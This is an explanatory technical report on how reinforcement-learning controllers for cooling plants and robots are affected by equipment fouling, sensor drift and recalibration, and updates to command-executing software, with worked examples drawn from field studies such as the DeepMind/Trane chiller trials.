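# Learned controllers on changing equipment: degradation, recalibration, software updates and adaptation from limited data

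## What is a learned controller, and what does it assume stays constant?

A learned controller is a computer program that chooses the settings of a physical system, such as a cooling plant or a chemical reactor, using a rule or predictive model that engineers fitted to data instead of writing by hand. The data usually come from the system's own operation and include instrument readings, the settings at the time, and the energy the equipment then used. The program can find combinations of settings that a human designer would be unlikely to try. But the data describe the equipment as it was when they were recorded, and equipment changes. Scale builds up in heat exchangers, thermometers go out of calibration until a technician resets them, and programmers rewrite the software that sends the settings to the machines.

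### The control loop

Engineers call the physical system under control the *plant*. Sensors measure it, and actuators (valves, pumps, fan motors) act on it. The simplest controller connects one sensor to one actuator, which it moves to reduce the error, the gap between the sensor reading and a target value called the *setpoint*. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning, describes most control loops in buildings as having at least two terms. A proportional term responds to the present error but always leaves some of it, so an integral term adds up the error over time and keeps adjusting the actuator until the error is gone.

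A large plant has many of these lower-level loops, and a program of hand-written rules usually chooses their setpoints. A learned controller can take that program's place. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues also describe learned programs that tune an existing loop, replace it, or work alongside an optimiser with an explicit model of the plant. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes the same layering in chemical plants, where choosing setpoints is called setpoint scheduling.

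A controller in this upper position sets a target water temperature, such as 44°F, rather than operating valves directly. A loop inside the cooling machine then adjusts the compressor to reach that target. If the machine gets dirty, the loop runs the compressor harder, which uses more electricity but keeps the water at 44°F, at least until the machine reaches its limit. Until then, the temperature record looks normal.

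### Learning from records

Most of the controllers discussed here come from *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods for improving decisions from their results. At each step, the program receives an observation, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*, that scores the result. In a cooling plant, the reward can be the negative of the energy used. The rule that maps observations to actions is the *policy*. The *action value*, written $Q(s,a)$, is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the policy. Given a good estimate of $Q$, the controller can search the available actions and take the one with the highest estimated value.

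The estimate of $Q$ has to come from somewhere. In a simulator a program can try millions of actions at no cost. A plant that cools an occupied building allows little of that, so engineers start from *offline data*, the logs of past operation under whichever controller was then in charge. (Such logs turn out to be poor teachers, for reasons that go beyond their age.)

### Two chiller plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a provider of building-management systems, tried this on two working cooling plants. One site was a university campus, and the other was a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

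In a plant of this type, warm indoor air passes over coils of cold water and gives up its heat. The warmed water returns to a *chiller*, which works like a refrigerator and moves the heat into a second loop, the condenser water. Pumps carry the condenser water to a cooling tower outside, where part of it evaporates and cools the rest. Compressors, pumps and tower fans all draw electricity, and they trade off against each other. Running the tower harder makes the condenser water colder, which reduces the compressor's work. The balance that uses the least electricity depends on the weather, the building's demand for cooling (its *load*) and how many machines are running. Trane's rule-based program handled this trade-off coarsely. The learned controller often set a lower target temperature for the condenser water than Trane's program did, and in those situations the plant as a whole used less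 power.

Every five minutes, the learned controller, BCOOLER, took in 50 observations, which the engineers had picked from 176 available measurements, and returned 12 actions. At one site, these included a water temperature between 40 and 52°F for each of three chillers, a cooling-tower temperature, a condenser-water flow, and the number of pumps and towers to run. The number of chillers to run was also on the list, but a hand-written rule decided it because chillers should not switch on and off more than once every two hours, and BCOOLER predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

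Those predictions came from an ensemble of ten neural networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Each network took the 50 observations and a candidate set of 12 actions, and predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 other quantities, such as water temperatures, that the building managers wanted to keep within limits. At each step, the controller generated up to about 100,000 candidate sets, discarded those predicted to break a limit, and ranked the rest by predicted energy use, with a penalty for differences between the ten networks' predictions. It usually took the top candidate, but in 5% of steps it tried a promising one for which the predictions differed, to learn from the result. The system retrained the networks every day on all the data collected so far, which grew by about 300 records a day.

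Over three months at each site, BCOOLER used about 9% and 13% less energy than Trane's controller. The two controllers ran on alternate days. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) assigns the 9% to the campus and the 13% to the mixed-use building. BCOOLER kept within the managers' limits about as often as Trane's controller did. Luo and colleagues add that Trane's rules had been tuned beforehand, so the saving over an average plant would probably be larger. The savings also grew during the experiment, which could not separate three possible causes: the networks had more data, the team had fixed software, and autumn weather may have left more room for improvement.

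Learned control of cooling systems predates this work and has advanced since. Google reported in 2016 that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling at one of its data centres by 40%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count the data-centre work as confirmed reinforcement learning, citing the lack of a public primary source that shows what kind of controller it was, although Luo and colleagues call its core algorithm similar to their own. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) combined a learned controller for a four-chiller university plant with forecasts of cooling demand, and reports power savings of up to 28% over a rule-based baseline. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), learned control in data centres has expanded from the cooling plant alone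 to choosing airflow and computing schedules together.

In reporting their 2022 experiments, Luo and colleagues described how a plant can change while a controller is still learning to run it. Chillers lose capacity over months to years as their heat exchangers foul and corrode, then recover at once after a cleaning. Temperature sensor readings drift, then jump when someone recalibrates the sensors. The software that read BCOOLER's actions and sent commands to the equipment changed several times during the live experiment.

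### Three maps that fitting treats as fixed

Each of those changes strikes a different part of the loop, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let $a$ be the action the controller requests, $u$ the command the equipment actually receives, $s$ the true condition of the plant and $o$ the set of readings that comes back. One step of the loop is then

$u = g(a)$

$s' = f(s, u, \text{noise})$

$o = h(s)$

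where $s'$ is the plant's condition one step later. The map $g$ stands for the command-executing software. It is easy to forget, because one tends to think of a command as simply happening. In the chiller plants, though, the building-management system ran safety checks on each action and could modify it before passing it to the equipment. The map $f$ is the plant's physical response. Bloor and colleagues use an equation of the same form for chemical processes, with the last term covering disturbances and uncertain parameters. The map $h$ is the sensors.

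A learned controller has access only to the action $a$ and the observation $o$. Suppose the software adds $c$ degrees to a requested water temperature $a$, the chiller overshoots its target by $d$ degrees, and the thermometer reads $b$ degrees too high. The reading is then $a + b + c + d$, and only the sum of the three errors, $b + c + d$, can be determined from that loop's logged data. This hardly matters while the sum stays constant, because a controller fitted to the data learns to compensate for it, as BCOOLER did with a miscalibrated thermometer. If one of the errors later changes, the learned compensation will be wrong.

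To see why, consider what fitting does. BCOOLER's networks minimised squared error, and the prediction that minimises squared error for a given observation and action is the average of the outcomes on record for that pair. This is the right answer if every record came from the same $g$, $f$ and $h$. Now take some invented numbers. For a certain observation and action, a plant draws 500 kW on each of 90 days. A crew then cleans the chiller, and for the next 10 days the same observation and action cost 450 kW. A network fitted to all 100 days, with no input that gives the cleaning away, predicts

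$(90 \times 500 + 10 \times 450)/100 = 495$ kW,

which is almost exactly the old plant. Ten networks fitted to the same 100 days will tend to agree on 495, so a penalty for disagreement does not help much. Nor does daily retraining, when each day adds only one more day to the pile. If the error were the same for every action, the ranking of actions would survive it and the controller would still choose well. But a cleaning makes the compressor cheaper to run relative to the tower fans, so the best balance between them can shift.

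Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that the standard rules for tuning hand-designed lower-level loops also assume a fixed plant, so the tuning must be repeated when the plant changes. However, a loop with an integral term keeps correcting its error whatever the cause, provided its sensor is accurate, while a network that predicts power has no such correction built in.

*Non-stationarity* is change over time in $g$, $f$ or $h$. Researchers often use the word more broadly. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) applies it to a change in any component that bears on the decision, and its eight sources of change include the reward and the time horizon. A building owner who starts to care about peak demand instead of total energy has changed the problem in this broader sense, even though the equipment is the same. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation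 Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) counts anything that alters an action after the controller chooses it as a change in the plant's dynamics, which makes $g$ part of $f$. That is reasonable from the controller's side, because the controller only encounters the two together. Keeping them separate is useful in practice because a software update, unlike a layer of scale, has an author, a date and usually a version number.

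Research has covered the three maps unevenly. Recalibrating a thermometer is routine in a plant and changes $h$, but none of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for their comparison tests a change in the observation mechanism, the counterpart of $h$. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) also calls such changes underexplored.

Whether $f$ changes depends partly on what $s$ includes. If $s$ included the thickness of the scale along with the temperatures and flows, $f$ would never change, because a dirty chiller obeys the same physics as a clean one. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) uses a hidden parameter, never observed by the controller, that slowly alters the plant's response. Similarly, this report puts what changes within minutes or hours, such as temperatures, flows and load,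 in $s$, and the slow condition of the equipment in $f$. A hot afternoon is therefore not non-stationarity, because the plant responds to heat by the same rule as it did yesterday and the controller has a reading of the outdoor temperature. The first heatwave in the records can still do similar damage, because models fitted to data may not hold far beyond their training conditions, as Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) warn in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*. From outside, a controller that fails in unfamiliar weather looks much like one whose plant has changed.

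### Drift, jumps and conditions that return

How a change unfolds matters as much as where it occurs. It can be a gradual *drift*, such as the loss of heat transfer in a fouling exchanger, or a sudden *jump*, such as a cleaning, a recalibration or a software update. Some changes also recur. In cold weather, some chiller plants switch to a second operating mode that cools the water passively with the compressors off. Several of the controller's actions then have no effect until the weather warms up and the plant switches back.

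These patterns call for conflicting treatment of old data. Run and Ding, who survey controllers that adapt from their recent history without retraining, point out that a sudden change favours forgetting, gradual drift favours giving recent evidence more weight, and recurring conditions favour a long memory that can retrieve the right records. No single rule about the age of data suits all three. A controller that keeps only the past month of data follows a fouling chiller well but has discarded last winter's records by the time the next winter arrives. One that keeps everything, as BCOOLER's daily retraining did, still has last winter's records, but it also has every record from before the last cleaning, and its loss function doesn't mark those as out of date. At the two chiller plants, however, the logs from Trane's controller covered less than a year, so they were missing at least part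 of the annual cycle.

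## How do fouling, corrosion and recalibration change what the controller sees?

Fouling and corrosion change how a chiller responds to a command, which is the map $f$. Sensor drift and recalibration change the readings, the map $h$, and sometimes $f$ as well, because some of a plant's thermometers also steer its machines. (Software updates change $g$ and are a separate matter.)

### How a thin deposit slows the flow of heat

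A chiller moves heat through the walls of metal tubes in two places. In its *evaporator*, the building's chilled water gives up heat to cold refrigerant. In its *condenser*, hot refrigerant passes that heat on to the condenser water. Deposits on the tubes add another layer for the heat to cross, and most deposits conduct heat far less well than metal.

The condenser fouls and corrodes the most. Evaporation in the cooling tower concentrates the minerals dissolved in the water. Calcium carbonate dissolves less readily in warm water than in cold, so it crystallises as scale on the condenser tubes, where the water heats up. Microbes also grow well there. Thermopedia, an online encyclopedia of heat transfer, puts their best temperatures at about 20 to 50°C, and the water also carries nutrients and plenty of air from the tower. Bacteria form a slimy film that catches passing dirt and can make the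 water beneath it acidic enough to attack the metal. Corrosion then turns part of the tube into a layer that conducts heat poorly.

Engineers describe how easily heat crosses an exchanger with the *overall heat transfer coefficient*, $U$, the number of watts that pass through each square metre for each degree of difference between the two fluids. Its reciprocal is a resistance, and resistances in series add. If the deposit has resistance $R_f$, then

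$1/U = 1/U_{\text{clean}} + R_f$

If a clean exchanger has $U_{\text{clean}}$ = 5,000 W/m²K and gains a deposit with $R_f$ = 0.000044 m²K/W, then $1/U$ = 0.000200 + 0.000044 = 0.000244, so $U$ falls by 18% to about 4,100 W/m²K. To move the same heat, the temperature difference across the tubes has to grow by 22%. A biofilm 0.03 mm thick would be enough to cause this, because biofilm is mostly water and conducts heat about as well as still water.

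The value 0.000044 is the fouling that the American industry allows for when it rates condensers cooled by tower water. It is a design allowance, not a measured average, and comes from the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI), a manufacturers' trade association. AHRI's *Fouling Factors* (1997) acknowledges that nobody had yet produced experimental data for condensers, though there were data for evaporators, whose water usually circulates in a closed loop and stays cooler and cleaner. In evaporator tests with various tubes, water speeds and both clean and dirty water, even the worst case built up less than 11.6% of the allowance, which would lower $U$ by only 2.5% in the example above. AHRI therefore cut the evaporator allowance by more than half and kept the condenser allowance unchanged. Its rating standard still uses both values (AHRI, 2023).

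The better an exchanger transfers heat when clean, the larger the percentage of $U$ it loses to a given deposit. The same deposit on an exchanger with $U_{\text{clean}}$ = 1,000 W/m²K would lower $U$ by only 4%, because it would add little to an already large resistance. Manufacturers have spent decades reducing the resistance that remains when the exchanger is clean. By 1997, according to AHRI, many machines ran with a gap of 2°F between the refrigerant and the water leaving the exchanger, compared with 5 or 6°F in older machines.

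### Fast at first, then slow

Deposits rarely grow at a constant rate. As the layer thickens, the moving water strips material from it faster, until removal keeps pace with growth. The usual description is the Kern-Seaton curve,

$R_f(t) = R^*(1 - \exp(-t/T))$

where $R^*$ is the resistance at which the deposit levels off and $T$ sets the pace. Suppose $R^*$ is 0.000044 m²K/W and $T$ is 60 days (an invented figure). The exchanger in the example has then lost 8% of its $U$ after 30 days, 12% after 60 and 17% after 180. Some surfaces also stay clean for a while before the curve begins. This induction period can last anything from a few seconds to several months.

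Fouling changes a plant fastest in the weeks when the deposit first takes hold. Once the deposit levels off, the plant is nearly stationary again, though less efficient. Operators may choose to leave it that way, because there is little to gain from removing a deposit that quickly reaches its limit, as *Quantifying the ‘implementation gap’ for antifouling coatings* by Magens, Ishiyama and Wilson shows. In the paper's case study of a heat exchanger scaling up in water, the cheapest schedule was to clean after every 64 days of operation, or every 100 days with a non-stick coating. An owner who changes the tubes or the coating therefore changes the timing of the fouling and cleaning cycles in the data, as well as the level of the readings.

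Cleaning reverses the loss at once because the deposit is a separate term in the sum. Brushing the tubes returns $R_f$ to roughly zero, and the metal underneath conducts as well as before. Cleaning only partly reverses corrosion, because brushing can remove the oxide but cannot replace the lost metal. Rough cleaning can also cause damage, so $U_{\text{clean}}$ should fall a little over the years. Some recoveries don't appear in any maintenance log, because pieces of biofilm sometimes break away during normal operation, which clears one surface and may block another downstream.

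### What fouling costs in electricity

An 18% fall in $U$ raises electricity use by less than 18%. The compressor has to lift heat from the evaporator's temperature to the condenser's, and the temperature differences across the tubes are a small part of that lift. In an AHRI example, both exchangers start clean and then acquire a deposit with a thermal resistance of 0.000044 m²K/W. The refrigerant goes from 42 to 41°F in the evaporator and from 97 to 98°F in the condenser, so the lift grows from 55 to 57°F. Electricity use rises by 8%, from 0.60 to 0.65 kW per ton of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed).

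That figure is illustrative and looks a little high. An ideal refrigeration cycle at those temperatures would require about 4% more energy for two extra degrees of lift. Real compressors are not ideal, but the calculation is a rough benchmark for the field reports, whose figures are far higher.

The most detailed of these is Ross, Cirtog and Swanson (2015), *Energy Savings Obtained Using the Online Automatic Tube Cleaning System*. They studied four office buildings in Sydney whose owners had installed equipment that sends sponge balls through the condenser tubes every 30 minutes. For each building, they fitted straight lines to monthly electricity use against cooling degree days, a measure of how warm the month was, before and after the installation. The lines implied savings of 24.5% to 26.5% in an average year.

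Clean tubes probably don't account for all of this saving. The meters covered the whole plant room, including pumps and fans, and Ross and colleagues, who work for a consultancy, had no data on how full the buildings were. Cleaning should help most in hot months, because the temperature drop across a deposit grows with the heat passing through it. In the fitted lines, though, most of the saving was in the part that did not depend on the weather. In one building, the extra electricity per degree day fell by 7%, while the amount used in a month with no degree days fell by 32%. In another, the falls were 8% and 51%. For cleaning alone to save 25% of an ideal chiller's electricity at AHRI's temperatures, the deposits would have had to add about 18°F of lift, compared with 2°F in AHRI's example.

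Other reports have similar gaps. *Data-Driven Cooling Tower Optimization* (2024) found that a cooling system moved 18% more heat per unit of energy, on average, with a water filter running than without it. But the filter's advantage held only 63% of the time, and some of the best results without the filter came in cool weather with unusual loads. Hudson Technologies (2020), a company that sells chiller services, reports that three chillers at a university went from 0.686 to 0.497 kW per ton after workers brushed the tubes, but the company had also adjusted water flows and "a variety of setpoints". The dirt was in the evaporators, where the experiments behind AHRI's allowance had found very little.

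None of this rules out large losses, since a badly neglected condenser can carry much more than the standard deposit.

 For a plant with ordinary water treatment, though, a loss of several per cent is easier to defend than a loss of a quarter.

### A clean chiller with warmer water

To rate a chiller as if its tubes were fouled, testers following AHRI's procedure run a clean machine with the condenser water slightly warmer, and the chilled water slightly colder, than the nominal conditions. The compressor then works against the same lift as it would with fouled tubes at the nominal conditions.

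A learned controller gets no measurement of the scale's thickness. Its data show a chiller drawing as much power as a clean one would with warmer condenser water, even though the thermometer shows that the water is no warmer. The chilled water stays at its setpoint. If deposits have narrowed the tubes, the pumps also work harder. According to Thermopedia, a 1 mm layer inside an 18 mm tube raises the pressure drop by about 60% at the same flow, before accounting for the deposit's roughness.

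The loss of capacity stays hidden for longer. Designers usually oversize exchangers, by 20% to 40% according to Ross and colleagues, so a fouled chiller can still meet an ordinary load. The shortfall appears when the load is high and the compressor is already at full output. The water temperature, normal for months, then rises above its setpoint within an afternoon. A controller trained in mild weather has no data showing this shortfall.

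BCOOLER's decisions may also affect how fast the tubes foul, because it controlled condenser-water flow, and slow water strips away less of a deposit than fast water does. Slower water caused a related problem in one of the Sydney buildings. About a year after the cleaning system went in, engineers fitted variable-speed drives to the pumps to save energy. The condenser water slowed by almost half, and the sponge balls got stuck in the tubes until the plant manager switched to smaller ones. A 15-minute objective would reward a controller for saving pump energy without penalizing it for scale that built up over the following months, though Luo and colleagues do not report such an effect.

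### Thermometers that wander

A sensor can become inaccurate while the plant stays the same. The simplest fault is an *offset*, which adds the same amount to every reading. A *gain error* grows as the measured value moves away from the point where the sensor is correct. For example, a thermometer might be correct at 40°F but exaggerate every difference from there by 5%. It would read 0.25°F high in chilled water at 45°F and 2.25°F high in condenser water at 85°F, so a check at 45°F would barely reveal the fault. In *drift*, the offset or the gain error grows with time.

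Recalibration removes a sensor's error in one step. A technician compares the sensor with a reference and resets it, so the next reading differs from the last even though the water has not changed. *Operational Faults*, part of the documentation for the building simulation program EnergyPlus, lists sensor offsets separately from fouling. One of its examples is an offset in a chiller's supply-water thermometer.

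Luo and colleagues compared two temperatures in a real plant: that of the water leaving a chiller and that in the common pipe that all the chillers feed. When only one chiller runs, the same water passes both thermometers, so the readings should match, but many did not. In one plot, the points jumped when someone calibrated the chiller sensors. Luo and colleagues point out that even two perfect thermometers might disagree slightly because they sit in different places.

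The harm an error does depends on how the controller uses the reading. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, simulated 20 zones in which a controller increased ventilation whenever measured carbon dioxide passed 1,000 parts per million, and compared its decisions with those of a controller given the true concentration. The two disagreed 2.6% of the time with ordinary drift and 7% of the time with eight times as much drift, but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly differed.

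This is reassuring only for controllers that switch something on or off at a threshold. Errors mattered only near that threshold, and with ordinary drift, unneeded interventions were about as common as missed ones, so their effects could cancel in an average. The simulation was also not calibrated to any real building. BCOOLER, by contrast, tried to run a plant right at a temperature limit, where a 2°F error in one thermometer directly affects the result.

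### The 2°F correction

The building managers at one of the chiller plants set an upper limit of 45°F on the supply water, measured by a thermometer in the common pipe. Supplying warmer water takes less compressor work, so in some situations BCOOLER aimed for a temperature as close to 45°F as possible. The chiller, however, used a different thermometer. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes the loop inside such a machine as working from the sensor at the chiller's own outlet. The loop therefore holds that sensor's reading constant, whatever the water's actual temperature.

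At this plant, the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the supply sensor. Suppose first that the chiller's sensor was faulty. With a setpoint of 45°F, the chiller cooled the water until its own sensor read 45°F, but the water was actually at 43°F, which was colder than necessary and wasted energy. BCOOLER learned from the data that it could set 47°F and get water at 45°F, the permitted limit.

If a technician then corrects the chiller's sensor and the controller keeps the setpoint at 47°F, the chiller will deliver water at 47°F, which is 2°F over the limit. This is an inference from the numbers that Luo and colleagues give. They do not report that it happened.

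They also do not say which of the two thermometers was wrong, but correcting either one puts the controller over the limit. If the supply sensor had been reading 2°F low, the water was at 47°F all along, and correcting the sensor raises its reading from 45 to 47°F. In the notation used earlier, the supply reading is $a + b + c + d$, and the errors $b + c + d$ added up to −2°F before the repair. Either repair brings the sum of these errors to zero.

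The two repairs do differ in which map they alter. A sensor that only reports belongs to $h$, and resetting it changes nothing but the record. A sensor that a lower-level loop relies on belongs to $h$ and also shapes $f$, since resetting it changes how cold the water gets for a given setpoint. It is also the harder fault to notice, because the loop keeps bringing its reading back to the setpoint. If such a sensor drifts upwards by 2°F while the setpoint stays put, the water gets 2°F colder and the lift grows by 2°F. That is the same extra lift as in AHRI's fouling example, and on the power meter the two could look alike. (How to tell them apart is a question for fault detection.)

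A conventional program with a fixed setpoint of 45°F would have benefited from the repair of the chiller's sensor, because its water had been too cold and would now be at the right temperature. The same repair makes the learned controller exceed the upper temperature limit, because it had learned setpoints that offset the sensor's error. If the sensor had instead read 2°F low, BCOOLER would have learned to use a setpoint of 43°F, and after a repair it would have kept making water 2°F too cold. This could waste electricity for some time, because water that is too cold doesn't break the upper limit or set off an alarm.

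Daily retraining would correct the mistake, but slowly. Suppose the records hold 60 comparable days from before the repair, and the networks average over old and new days. After 10 new days, the estimated gap between setpoint and supply reading has shrunk from 2°F to 2 × 60/70 = 1.7°F, so the controller chooses a setpoint of 46.7°F, which is still 1.7°F over the limit. Halving the error takes 60 days after the repair. A network whose inputs happen to reveal the repair would do better. In practice, BCOOLER might not stay in control that long, because the system could automatically switch it off and return control to Trane's program if it broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount.

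The table assumes that the load, the weather and the controller's setpoints stay constant, so any change in the data comes from fouling, corrosion or recalibration.

| Change | Pattern over time | Map altered | What the controller observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale, biofilm or dirt builds up | Drift over weeks to years, often levelling off | $f$ | Power rises; water temperatures look normal until the compressor reaches its limit |
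| Corrosion attacks the tubes | Drift over years | $f$ | Power rises, and cleaning brings back only part of the loss |
| A crew cleans the tubes | Jump | $f$ | Power falls at once; water temperatures stay at their setpoints |
| A sensor that only reports drifts | Drift | $h$ | Its reading moves away from those of neighbouring sensors; power stays the same |
| A technician recalibrates that sensor | Jump | $h$ | Its reading steps to a new value; power stays the same |
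| The chiller's own sensor drifts | Drift | $h$ and $f$ | Its reading stays at the setpoint, while the supply temperature and power move |
| A technician recalibrates the chiller's own sensor | Jump | $h$ and $f$ | Its reading jumps and returns to the setpoint; the supply temperature and power settle at new values |

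## What happens when the software that carries out the commands changes?

Updating the software that executes commands can quickly change how a cooling plant responds, without any change to the equipment. In the notation used earlier, an update replaces one map $g$ with another, so the same request $a$ produces a different command $u$. Luo and colleagues report that engineers updated this software several times while BCOOLER was running, whenever they found an improvement. They do not describe the individual updates or estimate the effect of each one. A fair test would have required running two policies side by side through a range of weather, and the experiments were too short for that.

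### Between the request and the machine

A request passes through several stages, and each has settings that a programmer can change. BCOOLER could move a setpoint only in whole multiples of a fixed step, because the equipment accepted nothing finer. The building-management system then checked the request and could alter it. A network carried the result to the chiller, whose own loop worked towards the new setpoint. (Strictly, that loop acts on $u$ and so belongs to $f$, but its tuning is a set of numbers in a program, and those numbers change the way programs do.)

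The table follows one request, to raise a chiller's setpoint from 44 to 47°F, through some invented updates.

| Stage | Update or fault | Result of the same request |
|---|---|---|
| Safety check | New upper limit of 45°F | The setpoint stops at 45°F |
| Rate limit | At most 0.5°F per five-minute step | The setpoint reaches 47°F on the sixth step |
| Unit conversion | The software reads "raise by 3" as degrees Celsius | The setpoint rises by 5.4°F, to 49.4°F |
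| Lower-level loop | Gentler tuning | The setpoint changes at once, but the water takes longer to follow |
| Communication | Messages wait five minutes in a queue | Nothing happens for five minutes |
| Communication | The message gets lost | The setpoint stays at 44°F |

Unit errors are a realistic concern. Luo and colleagues found that some sensors in their plant data used different units from the limits meant to apply to them.

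An upper limit on setpoints can do harm even when it looks sensible. BCOOLER, for example, used a 47°F setpoint to offset a thermometer error. A programmer who knew about the managers' 45°F limit on the supply water but not about the thermometer error might cap all chiller setpoints at 45°F. The supply water would then go back to 43°F, wasting the energy that BCOOLER had learned to save. Requests for 45, 46 and 47°F would also have identical results, so new data could not help the controller choose between them.

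The old records still accurately show what the controller requested and what followed, but the new software carries out the same requests differently. Run and Ding list this kind of shift among the problems that fixed-environment benchmarks tend to miss.

### A new rate limit, step by step

Suppose the software used to pass on a 3°F change at once, and an update limits it to 0.5°F per five-minute step. The command now depends on the previous command as well as on the request:

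$u_t = u_{t-1} + \text{clip}(a_t - u_{t-1},\ -0.5,\ 0.5)$

where "clip" cuts off anything outside the range from −0.5 to 0.5. If the controller keeps asking for 47°F, the setpoint is 44.5°F for the first five minutes, 45°F for the next five and 45.5°F for the five after that. After 15 minutes, it has risen by 1.5°F. A controller that looks 15 minutes ahead therefore sees half the effect it learned to expect. The other half does arrive, but too late to count.

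For BCOOLER, the size of the error would depend on the prediction. Its networks predicted the highest temperature reading in the next 15 minutes to check it against an upper limit. If the water keeps up with the setpoint, that reading would rise by 1.5°F, half the previous 3°F. The networks also predicted average power over the same period to estimate energy use. The setpoint would rise by an average of $(0.5 + 1.0 + 1.5)/3 = 1.0$°F over that period, a third of the previous 3°F, so no single correction factor would fix both predictions.

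Retraining on new data creates a different problem. Under the new limit, a request for 50°F has the same result within 15 minutes as a request for 47°F, so the networks would learn that the larger request is no riskier. Because the setpoint would now move slowly and BCOOLER made a new decision every five minutes, it would probably have time to lower its request before the water got too warm. But it generated its candidate actions around the previous one, mostly in small steps. If it treated its last request as the previous action, it would search around 47°F while the actual setpoint was still 44.5°F. Including the actual setpoint in the controller's observations avoids this.

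### Measurements from robots and vehicles

Robotics researchers have measured such effects by changing how a robot carries out commands while leaving the policy unchanged. In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated arm. In some runs they halved every command, so the arm moved half as far as the policy had planned. In others they cut the commands to 30% partway through the task, and in a third set they reduced the stiffness of the arm's lower-level control loop to 15%. The policy's success rate fell from 95% to 42% on average. Small constant errors could be worse. On a simulated two-armed robot, shifting every joint target by 1.7 to 2.9 degrees lowered success from about 81% to 14%. None of these changes were visible in the camera images until the robot moved.

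The tuning of the lower-level loop also affects performance. In *APEX*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran one type of learned policy on four simulated tasks with 48 different loop settings, and it succeeded 27% of the time on average. To test how much of the failure was due to the policy, they replayed expert demonstrations through mismatched loops without it, and these succeeded only 62.5% of the time. In *WasserMan* (2026), a benchmark for underwater robots, removing the loop's integral term while keeping the policy unchanged increased early progress on opening a hatch, but none of 30 runs completed the task.

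A policy can apparently learn to work with most loop settings, but problems start when the settings change after training. *Tune to Learn* (2026) reports policies with success rates above 95% at every loop setting in one comparison, after a search over training options. According to *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026), engineers usually keep the settings used during data collection, or a simulator's defaults, rather than choosing settings to suit the policy. Users cannot read the internal settings of the commercial arm that Zhao and colleagues used for their physical tests, so if a firmware update changed them, the only evidence would be a change in how the arm moves.

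Delay can make a controller overcorrect. If a car doesn't respond immediately to a steering command, the controller may steer further, and then both corrections take effect. *Adaptive Actuator Delay Compensation for a Vehicle Lateral Control System* (2023) lists oscillation, smaller stability margins and sometimes instability as the usual results of slow steering actuators. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) describes walking policies that were trained in a simulator whose actuators responded instantly. These policies could not take a single step without falling. Policies from a second simulator, which ran the actuators' real control code with hand-tuned delays, also failed to take a step because the mechanism added further delays that varied with the size of the movement.

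comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software, measures the delay instead. Its release notes for *openpilot 0.9.9* describe a program that estimates, during driving, how long a car takes to reach the sideways acceleration the software commanded. This delay varies between car models and even between cars of the same model, and the company's driving model depends on it. At first the program only recorded its estimates, but the company started using them for steering with *openpilot 0.10*.

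Not every policy degrades. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) describes a two-legged robot whose policy forms an internal summary of how the robot is currently responding. Changing the simulated dynamics shifted that summary considerably but barely affected the robot's running.

The failure rates do not apply to a cooling plant. The researchers made these changes on purpose, mostly in simulation, and many were larger than a careful engineer would make on a working system. Small errors also matter less in a cooling plant: a peg that misses its hole by a few millimetres has failed, whereas water that arrives a degree too cold only wastes some electricity. But in a cooling plant too, a policy can go on issuing the same sensible commands while the results get much worse.

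### Commands that never arrive

A lost message can do lasting damage if the controller learns from it. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in an occupied Indiana house heated by an electric heat pump. The study compared a reinforcement-learning controller with *model predictive control*, which uses a model of the building to plan the coming hours, carries out the first step and then plans again. Both controllers planned 24 hours ahead in hourly steps, using the same simple kind of thermal model. Only the reinforcement-learning controller kept adjusting its model during the test, normally once a day.

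Model predictive control ran in February and March 2023, and the reinforcement learning controller ran in January and February 2025. The researchers compared 23 usable days from each with 65 days of ordinary thermostat control, adjusting for outdoor temperature. Model predictive control reduced the heat pump's energy use by 18.1%, and reinforcement learning reduced it by 20.9%. With so few days, the uncertainty ranges are wide (roughly 4 to 31% and 3 to 38%, respectively), and the difference between the two controllers could easily be due to chance.

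Much of the learned controller's saving came from keeping the house colder. The indoor temperature averaged 18.3°C, compared with 19.1°C under model predictive control and 19.9°C under the ordinary thermostat, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. When the researchers also adjusted for indoor temperature, the savings fell to 8.0% for reinforcement learning and 11.3% for model predictive control. The learned controller's main advantage was in labour, as Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting it up in another house would take six working days instead of nine.

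Both controllers planned power levels for the heat pump but could not set them directly, because the thermostat accepted only temperature setpoints, in steps of 0.5°C. The software therefore sent the next planned temperature, rounded to the nearest step, so a planned rise from 20.0 to 20.2°C would have had no effect. The thermostat also used its own sensor, while the controllers used one in the return-air duct. The thermostat often switched the heating off earlier than the controllers had planned.

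Because of these mismatches, the controller learned from biased data. Over the month, its estimate of how much the sun warmed the house drifted below zero, as if sunshine cooled the rooms. Mulayim and colleagues suggest that the gap between planned and actual power and the lack of deliberate variation in the controller's actions caused the drift, but they cannot separate the two effects with their data.

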